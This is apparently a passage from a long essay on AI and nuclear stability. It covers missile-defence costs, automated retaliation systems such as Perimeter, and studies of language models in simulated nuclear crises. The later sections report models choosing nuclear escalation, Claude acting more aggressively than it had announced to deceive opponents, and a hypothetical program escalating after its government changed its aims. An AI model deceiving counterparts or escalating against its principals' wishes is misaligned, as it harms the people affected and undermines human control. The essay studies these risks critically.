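Automating the intellectual labour is the easiest step to accept. Pimpale acknowledges that AI is much better at software than at electrical or mechanical engineering, but he expects other fields to follow. AI has improved so quickly that the mid-2030s may be a conservative estimate.

His evidence for the tenfold saving is weaker. It includes the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and the direct cost of what they sell 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall to roughly a third to a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut their direct costs, which include materials, components and technicians' wages, by about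 70 to 80 per cent.

That is possible, because a component's price covers engineering as well as parts. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device used to work out which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and for testing each design, and these costs are spread over very few sales. A country that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread them much further, whether or not it used AI.

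Physical tests are harder to speed up. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results. A factory also needs machine tools and trained workers before it can produce anything, and his forecast does not rely on better robots.

The price of reaching orbit has fallen by a factor of about twenty, mainly because of SpaceX, so very large savings in aerospace are clearly possible. But missile interceptors are still expensive. The SM-3 Block IIA, an American interceptor that hits warheads in space, costs about $30 million, up from about $27 million a few years ago. If AI made it ten times cheaper, it would still cost three times as much as the missile in Pimpale's example.

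### A hundred thousand interceptors

In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By the American Physical Society's figures, these could engage about 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together from one area, if they fired automatically. That might be enough against the missiles left after a successful first strike, but it would fall far short against an intact Chinese force, since China's three new silo fields alone have 320 silos.

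Each interceptor and its supporting satellite would weigh about 600 kilograms, and the whole constellation 60,000 tonnes. Launching it would take about 3,400 flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so maintaining the constellation would take almost 700 flights a year. The hardware and launches would cost about $380 billion at the lowest price that Stein and colleagues consider, $1.3 million per interceptor, and more than $3 trillion at the SM-3's price.

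With a tenfold saving, the United States could afford even the higher figure over several years. This is the strongest part of Pimpale's case, because a rich country can tolerate a bad cost-exchange ratio if its rival is poor enough or slow to respond. But if the rival switched to 100-second missiles, the same constellation could engage only about ten at once.

### Whether the rival stands still

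Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and that turning a sufficient lead into a first-strike capability would take two to five years. At the current gap, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished building. If both countries' costs then fell tenfold, the ratio between missiles and interceptors would not change. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on the gap widening. He thinks it may, because better AI helps develop still better AI and because governments may stop companies' secrets from leaking.

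Russia has no comparable AI industry, so it fits his argument better. But it does not need advanced AI to complicate a defence, because Soviet scientists had worked out many of the cheap countermeasures by the 1980s. Stein and colleagues describe several:

- Cheap rockets with no warheads could draw interceptors away from real missiles.
- Lasers on the ground could blind the satellites' sensors.
- Each warhead could have its own small engine unit, so that an interceptor that arrived after they separated could destroy only one of them. Russia tested this arrangement in 2017.

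AI may become good at telling warheads from decoys, such as empty balloons, by small differences in heat or movement. A rival can respond by making its warheads look like decoys, for instance by putting them inside balloons too.

### Whether a weaker state's arsenal only buys time

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts most of these objections to missile defence but still predicts that weaker nuclear states will lose in the end. On this view, an arsenal gives its owner time to develop AI and find more secure ways to retaliate. A state with no AI industry cannot use that time well, and richer rivals will eventually overwhelm it through better technology and economic pressure. The essay argues that China could probably keep up because it has its own AI companies, but that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers could not.

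The essay's main precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat. But Russia kept most of the arsenal, and the United States still could not attack it safely. North Korea is far poorer than Russia, yet a defence against ten of its missiles would still need thousands of interceptors. A country in economic decline can lose its allies, its markets and much of its influence and still be able to retaliate. Decline directly threatens the deterrent if the government can no longer pay to keep submarines at sea or missiles in working order.

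A state that is falling behind would also have warning of much of the danger, because nobody can launch tens of thousands of satellites in secret. The American Physical Society observes that a missile defence affects the arms race immediately but protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect. Besides trying to sabotage the leader's AI, the weaker state can respond in three main ways.

The weaker state can build a larger arsenal. Pimpale expects this to work in the short term but to fail once each new silo costs more to build than to defeat. Even then, the weaker state needs only enough extra weapons to make its rival doubt that it could stop them all.

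A rival can also choose weapons that avoid the leader's missile defence. A satellite that detects the exhaust of a rising missile is useless against a nuclear torpedo, a low-flying cruise missile or a bomb smuggled in by ship. The leader would need a separate defence against each. Some of these weapons would endanger everyone. American officials say that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable a constellation of interceptors along with many other countries' satellites.

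The remaining option is a treaty, but the earlier ones have ended. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept American and Soviet defences small, ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal, and doubts that the old two-sided model can work for three major nuclear powers. Russia can now add warheads to its missiles without breaking a treaty, and doing so is probably its quickest way to respond to Golden Dome.

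Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign an agreement that benefited only the weaker side. That may be true once a defence works, but before then, a government that does not know whether it will be ahead in ten years has some reason to limit both sides. It would also avoid paying for a very expensive satellite constellation. Other countries could count the satellites from the ground more easily than they could count warheads inside missiles, but they could not be sure what the satellites were for. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre, so inspectors would need to look inside large satellites before launch.

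## Automated warning and automated retaliation

A state that fears for its deterrent can also try to guarantee that its surviving weapons will be fired after an attack. AI that helped it do so would strengthen mutual vulnerability, because killing the state's leaders or cutting their communications would no longer prevent retaliation. But such a system might also retaliate for an attack that never happened.

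### From sensor to launch order

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the steps that led from a Soviet alarm to a launch:

1. Satellites or radars detect missiles, and a computer raises an alarm, graded from "a single target" to "a massive launch".
2. Officers check the alarm and pass it to the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces.
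3. A duty officer connects the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff in a secure conference call.
4. If they agree, they send a *preliminary command* from portable terminals, the so-called nuclear suitcases. This switches on the channels for launch orders, which in peacetime physically cannot carry one.
5. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
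6. The leaders order a launch, or decide against it.

Step 5 committed the Soviet Union to absorbing the first blow. The alternative is *launch on warning*, firing a retaliatory strike when sensors report an attack, before warheads land. Soviet planners considered it in the late 1960s and rejected it. They expected many of their silos to survive, and without forward bases abroad, their radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to allow much time to decide. In the early 1980s they moved partway toward it, preparing to fire after the first explosions but before the attack ended.

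AI could help at several of these steps. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile from a nearby submarine takes ten minutes to arrive, detecting and checking it takes four, and sending orders and firing takes three. The leaders then have three minutes to decide. If AI cut detection and checking to one minute, they would have six. Better software might also raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks.

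AI could also benefit command systems. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions American work on using AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattack. The most radical proposal is to let AI order retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need such a system because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president too little time to respond.

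Extra minutes of warning matter most to a government that might launch on warning, and Russia now says it might. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Neither condition explicitly requires the attack to be nuclear. Podvig suspects the wording may be partly meant to keep attackers uncertain, and thinks the old procedure is probably still in place in its essentials.

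### Perimeter

The best-known attempt to guarantee retaliation is Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built in case an American strike killed its leaders. Podvig explains that Perimeter was technically a means of communication. Its command missiles would have sent launch orders directly to the surviving silos, bypassing all intermediate headquarters. In *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Beudot says it entered service in 1985 and describes three duty officers deep under the Urals and sensors that register tremors, light and air pressure.

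Most writers also use the name for the reserve command post, which could order a launch only if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command, sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions, and contact with both the leaders and the General Staff had failed.

Accounts differ over whether a person or a machine would have made the final decision to launch. Blair (1993) called Perimeter a doomsday machine that could launch thousands of warheads automatically. He identified a Soviet test on 13 November 1984, in which two missiles flew 40 minutes apart, as a rehearsal. A RAND study likewise describes a system that could launch without orders from national leaders, and lists a false reading by that system as one of three routes to accidental nuclear war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, however, summarising a magazine investigation, describes one man in a bunker with a launch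 button.

Podvig has the best evidence on this point because he draws on Soviet documents. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode for Perimeter, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period after telling the adversary. The idea got too little support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. How much freedom the officers at the reserve post had is still unknown. Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union fully deployed Perimeter, and it may still be active in some form.

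Perimeter could deter an attack only if the adversary knew about it, which is the central joke of the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. Yet Moscow never tried to explain its procedures for retaliation to Washington. In a passage from Wired magazine quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two Russians who knew the system, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, said it had another purpose, which was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is sure that the missiles will fire even if he dies can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

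This is a good argument only for automation that allows a government to wait. Suppose that an attack has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone who could order retaliation, and that an automated backup would work four times out of five. The backup raises the chance of a retaliation order from 50 to 90 per cent, which gives leaders much less reason to fire early. An automatic launch on warning would make retaliation just as certain but would not allow the government to wait.

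A backup must also not fire by mistake. The designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact, but nobody could have tested whether they succeeded.

### The alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet centre for early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but the operators watching the satellite image saw no launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

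Petrov reported the alarm as false without proof. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and did not believe the United States would begin one with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, formally in service for only nine months, was unreliable. A 2024 article in War on the Rocks adds that ground radars had detected nothing, and argues that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov relied on.

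Podvig thinks the popular story, in which Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, somewhat exaggerates the danger. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the chain to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly. Even if the General Staff had believed it, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which would not have come. If he is right, the incident is a stronger argument against launch on warning than against computers.

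Other false alarms support this reading. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar station ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The program simulated a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the simulated impact. The Soviet Union did not begin its launch procedure then either. False warnings also put American forces on alert in 1979 and 1980, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) draws on declassified files about them.

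Even a much more accurate warning system could still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. The chance that any given alarm is real is then about 0.1 per cent. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance would rise only to about 9 per cent.

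In a crisis the same alarm means something quite different.

| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real, if an attack that day is a one-in-a-million event | Chance that an alarm is real, if the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 days | 0.1% | 91% |
| One in 100,000 days | 9% | 99.9% |

Petrov was in effect using the middle column. An officer who believed that war was imminent would use the last column, where better software makes an alarm almost impossible to dismiss. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times, even though in a crisis both sides are moving forces and a rival has the most reason to interfere with sensors.

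No one can properly measure the error rates of automated warning software, because no recordings of a real nuclear attack exist. Developers would have to train the software on simulations, and it might fail on anything the simulations left out. An adversary or a third party could try to feed it false signals or corrupt its training data. A government can also corrupt its own data. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and supplied it mainly with information that confirmed Soviet officials' fears.

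### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Horowitz thinks that AI's effect on strategic stability will depend less on the software than on how much people trust it, and that this trust passes through three stages. At first, people expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In 2003, for example, American crews overestimated the Patriot air-defence system's ability to tell friend from foe and fired on friendly forces.

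Disappointment then leads people to trust the technology less than it deserves, even as it improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were ready. With enough experience, expectations come to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. A speaker on the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to nuclear command, suggesting that AI might be destabilising at first and less so once everyone understands it.

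Trusting a warning program too much or too little could be dangerous. An officer may believe a bad program's false alarm, or ignore a good program's correct finding that another sensor has made an error. Horowitz allows that slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

Keeping a human in charge does not solve the problem by itself, because people can rely too much on automation. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right. Soviet officers were partly protected from this because their equipment was so poor.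 When a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres, only one obeyed it.

Calibrating trust may also be unusually hard in missile warning. Pilots learn an autopilot's limits over thousands of flights. A warning program that raises no false alarm for ten years will earn its users' trust, but they will have little evidence of whether it would recognise a real attack. Developers also replace AI models so quickly that officers may have to learn a new one before they understand the last.

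### Threats that need no decision

Automation could also make a threat to start a suicidal nuclear war more credible. Schelling's own solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". One of two climbers roped together cannot convincingly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge until the other gives in. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he cannot swerve.

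An automated launch system is more like the missing steering wheel, which commits a driver to a course, than the climber at the edge, who might fall by accident. If it worked perfectly, it would fire whenever the enemy crossed a stated line and at no other time, so only its errors introduce chance.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether an automated nuclear threat works better than one that leaves the decision to a human. They asked people in Britain to imagine that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both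 versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants, each of whom read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, because these might have exaggerated the contrast. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order.

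| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to attack Russian forces anyway | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

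In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9 per cent of those who read the non-automated version. Support for defying him was still between 42 and 47 per cent. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the research, also included a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicit raised the politicians' estimate of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. Their estimate was 34.3 per cent for the vague threat, 38.5 per cent for the explicit one and 39.1 per cent for the automated one.

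The results for members of Parliament are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought voters would more readily excuse them for backing down from an unprecedented threat. The result could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 117 participants.

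A threat gives its target a reason to obey only if obeying makes punishment less likely. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's perceived risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO defied Putin and by about 13 points if it did not. By these estimates, automation made giving in no more attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that fear of an accident might itself push a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would persuade Russia to switch the system off, but the scenario includes no such assurance.

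Real governments would also lack the certainty that the participants had. A driver in a game of chicken can see his opponent throw away the steering wheel, but satellites cannot show whether Russian software has a hidden override. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, so they would have good reason to announce such a system and secretly keep a way to stop it. If rivals expect this, the announcement will have much less effect. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim could help the side making it even if rivals only suspect it is true, but they did not test this.

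The experiments concern a use of automation very different from the Soviet Union's purpose in building Perimeter. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive because it was designed to retaliate after an attack. An automated threat in support of an invasion would exploit mutual vulnerability to take territory, whereas Jervis thought nuclear weapons should make taking territory harder.

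### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI, since they gain little from a faster or more automatic system and still run the risk of an accident. War games support this reasoning. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, players who feared that their command system was about to collapse often wanted to hand the launch decision to algorithms. The games were short and stressful, however, and players did not have to explain how they would build such a system.

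The United States fits the prediction. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. Scharre and Depp found in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was a lower priority than AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work. But the United States also has the world's strongest conventional forces, which could help explain its restraint.

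The theory fits the Soviet Union well, but it is harder to apply to Russia today. Evidence of Soviet fear does not depend on Perimeter, since nearly all the former Soviet officials interviewed in the National Security Archive collection had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Russia now has a large and varied arsenal, yet it is developing the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo and has discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to weaker conventional forces, which could lead Russia to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That may be true, but it adds a second cause to the theory. Inferring from Poseidon that Russia must lack confidence would instead make the theory impossible to refute.

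China looks like an exception because it agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. For decades its arsenal was small and its submarines were noisy, so it should have been more tempted by automation than the United States. Horowitz also expects autocrats to like algorithms because they distrust their own soldiers. China's growing arsenal, which could reach about 1,500 warheads by 2035, may explain the agreement. The agreement may also be weak evidence of what Chinese engineers are building.

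By Horowitz's argument, North Korea should be the most tempted of the four to automate retaliation, because it is a poor autocracy whose leaders have strong reason to fear a strike aimed at them personally. A 2022 North Korean law requires an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire, and there is no public evidence that a computer could launch the strike. Even so, the law closely fits Horowitz's argument.

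### Promises to keep humans in control

Four nuclear powers have made some public commitment to human control. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022. That year's American nuclear policy review also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China made its commitment in the 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

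Horowitz expects a government that fears a strike on its leaders to be less willing to give up an automatic trigger. If he is right, these promises of human control come mainly from the states least tempted to automate retaliation. The promises are also vague, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of "human control" or "human in the loop". Nobody outside a command system can check whether its software requires a person's approval.

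Most of the commitments concern the decision to launch, but AI is more likely to influence that decision through the information leaders receive. The word "informing" makes the American promise broader than a ban on automatic launch, but the promise does not specify how much an officer may rely on a program's assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that human control means little if AI speeds up events so much that people need AI to keep up. It proposes regular independent reviews of the whole nuclear system, including the parts that only supply information.

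As Podvig describes it, Perimeter would probably have satisfied a promise to keep a human in the loop, because people at the reserve post would have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch. They would have been unable to reach their leaders and would have relied on instruments that detected nuclear explosions.

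## Machine judgement in strategy

The officers at Perimeter's reserve post would still have been frightened humans. Payne thinks this human element matters more than the weapons. In 2018 he argued that AI could be a deeper revolution than nuclear weapons because it may change the kind of mind that makes strategy, which nuclear weapons left to humans.

### Payne's argument

Payne, taking the longest view, counts only two revolutions in strategy. The first came about 100,000 years ago, when humans developed the language, empathy and self-reflection on which strategy depends. The second is happening now, as machines begin to share the work. He does not count nuclear weapons as a revolution. Brodie apparently declared everything he had written obsolete when he heard about the atomic bomb, but Payne disagrees, because Cold War planners were still using the threat of violence to influence opponents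 they did not fully understand, as commanders had always done.

The argument has three premises:

1. Deterrence works through human psychology, including fear.
2. Machines need not share that psychology.
3. Governments will let machines shape strategic decisions.

Payne's main evidence for the first premise is the Cuban missile crisis. The recordings of Kennedy's meetings show confused and frightened people working out what to do as they went, although some American theorists had tried to reduce nuclear strategy to a game with calculable moves. Jervis's theory also depends on this premise, because it attributes caution to leaders' dread of losing control. If machines without that dread weighed the risks, the caution could disappear even while mutual vulnerability remained.

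Payne also worries that a machine may pursue a goal its government no longer holds. People often discover how much they care about something only after fighting begins. Suppose a government tells a program to protect its reputation for resolve in a dispute over an island, then decides after the first deaths that the island is not worth a war. A human general would probably notice the change, but the program might keep escalating to meet the original instruction.

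However, human fear is not always a safeguard. It made Soviet leaders more dangerous in 1983. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* calls the psychological assumptions behind deterrence "dubious at best". Payne accepts that human biases became a grave threat once people had nuclear weapons, but he sees no reason to assume that replacing them with AI would be safer.

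Jervis's argument can also hold without fear, as long as the decision-maker regards annihilation as far worse than losing a dispute. Suppose conceding is a loss of 10 for a state and annihilation is a loss of 10,000. A threat with a 10 per cent chance of ending in annihilation has an expected loss of 1,000, so the state should concede, and a machine could work that out without emotion. But a player that treats all defeats as equally bad would make the threat, because conceding guarantees defeat. The second premise therefore matters most if machines get this ranking wrong, or if they rank the outcomes correctly but underestimate the danger.

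### Twenty-one simulated crises

Eight years later, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in charge of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

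On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated the move by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

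At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a model went at least as far as threatening a strategic strike on the other's homeland. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
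| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession or surrender, even when it was losing badly.

The models also deceived each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which gave opponents reason to trust it. Once the crisis became nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

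Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. The share of all its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 per cent without a deadline to 100 per cent with one. In one crisis it was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, launched a large nuclear campaign that Gemini had not predicted. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

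GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both times it got there, it had picked a lower option and the accident rule raised it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the press coverage, takes its title from this result. The accidents make the result more relevant to Jervis's theory, in which leaders hold back because a limited clash might get out of hand. GPT-5.2 took that risk by escalating close to all-out war in a game where accidents could happen.

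The models could describe this danger. In a game against its own copy, Claude wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", and in the same turn it chose an expanded nuclear campaign. But in another game Claude identified a spiral and de-escalated, and two copies of GPT-5.2 got through a 40-turn crisis without using a nuclear weapon.

These results only partly support the second premise. In 2018 Payne had expected strategic AI to be free of human failings such as excessive optimism. Yet GPT-5.2 repeatedly predicted more restraint than its opponents showed, and it attributed Claude's deliberate deception to poor judgement. Language models seem to have picked up some human errors from the writing they learn from. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also allows that the taboo on nuclear use may be weaker than it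 looks, because only eighty years of human experience support it.

### A nuclear war that somebody wins

A simulated crisis has no real stakes, and the rules of Payne's simulation made escalation even more attractive. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Every game had a winner, including those that reached all-out war.

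This is the most serious problem with using the study to test Jervis's theory, which depends on all-out nuclear war having no winner. A model may have escalated on the last turn because it had no aversion to nuclear war, or simply because escalating made sense under the game's rules.

Another experiment also suggests that the goal matters. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the experiment cannot show which difference from Payne's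 study was decisive.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' escalation on their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and records of those meetings seldom become training data. If this is right, models have learned how strategists and governments talk about deterrence, but little of officials' hesitation about using nuclear weapons.

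Even the language a model reasons in can affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise the only nuclear power in a board game on whether to destroy a defenceless opponent. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In a separate test, adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the English prompt cut the rate from 93 to 37 per cent. But five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

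### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger test in August 2026 found far less nuclear use. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave these scenarios to eight models, with real countries as the decision-makers. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

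In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. It averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. That difference is not necessarily a bias, because states in different positions may have good reason to behave differently.

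The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest, because one counts answers and the other counts games. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the prompts and the way a crisis builds on earlier moves.

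GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes the effect of the set-up easy to see.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising a real nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Leading a fictional state, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Leading a fictional state, with a deadline | 100% of games |
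| Touchent | Advising the only nuclear power in a board game, with instructions to win | 93–100% of runs |

A single model can therefore look like a pacifist or a fanatic. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 recommended launching almost every time. Retaliation was impossible in that game, and Brodie expected human governments to be more tempted to launch under that condition too. But GPT-5.2 recommended launching even when its side was sure to win without a launch.

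The models also give inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changes. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts in the benchmark. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

### Comparison with human experts

None of this shows that people would do better. In a 2024 wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, 107 national security experts played in teams, and researchers had language models simulate the same teams. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which all five models tended to escalate suddenly. The models in both studies are long out of date.

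Neither the benchmark nor Payne's study includes human players. Comparing the models with what leaders have done since 1945 is unfair, because people also take risks in games that they would avoid in office. League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action. A fair test would have human experts play under Payne's rules, deadlines and accidents, and some might well use nuclear weapons in the game too.

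Companies have since replaced all three of the models Payne tested, and newer ones may be more cautious or more aggressive, so his percentages will soon be out of date. His broader finding, that a model's restraint in one setting does not guarantee restraint in another, should last longer because a government cannot test its software in a real nuclear crisis beforehand.

### Advice to a human who decides

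Payne observes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. Their count includes Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz leave out. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the remaining danger to humans.

This objection defeats the idea that a chatbot will soon launch missiles, but Payne's third premise requires only that machines shape the decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present systems could do so by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that several AI systems could compound one another's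 effects even if none of them controls a weapon.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that one recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers. An aide who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An aide who already favours a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one, and then show the president only that answer. This fits the name "decision laundering", one of five failures that *Position* (Matlin 2026) identifies in wargames run with language models. Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

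Speed can also remove much of the benefit of having a human decide. In Payne's simulation, each side produced about 1,200 words of reasoning per turn, which would take a leader around five minutes to read. If the rival's next move came after two minutes, the leader would have to approve a move based on a summary or fall behind. Kennedy's advisers talked for 43 hours in the recorded meetings of 1962, which gave them time to become frightened and to change their minds.

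Little public evidence shows how much weight any president or general gives to such advice, so the third premise remains a forecast. It is plausible because armed forces are already adopting language models for planning and analysis, and a staff that relies on them every day is unlikely to stop using them in an emergency.

### A different kind of revolution

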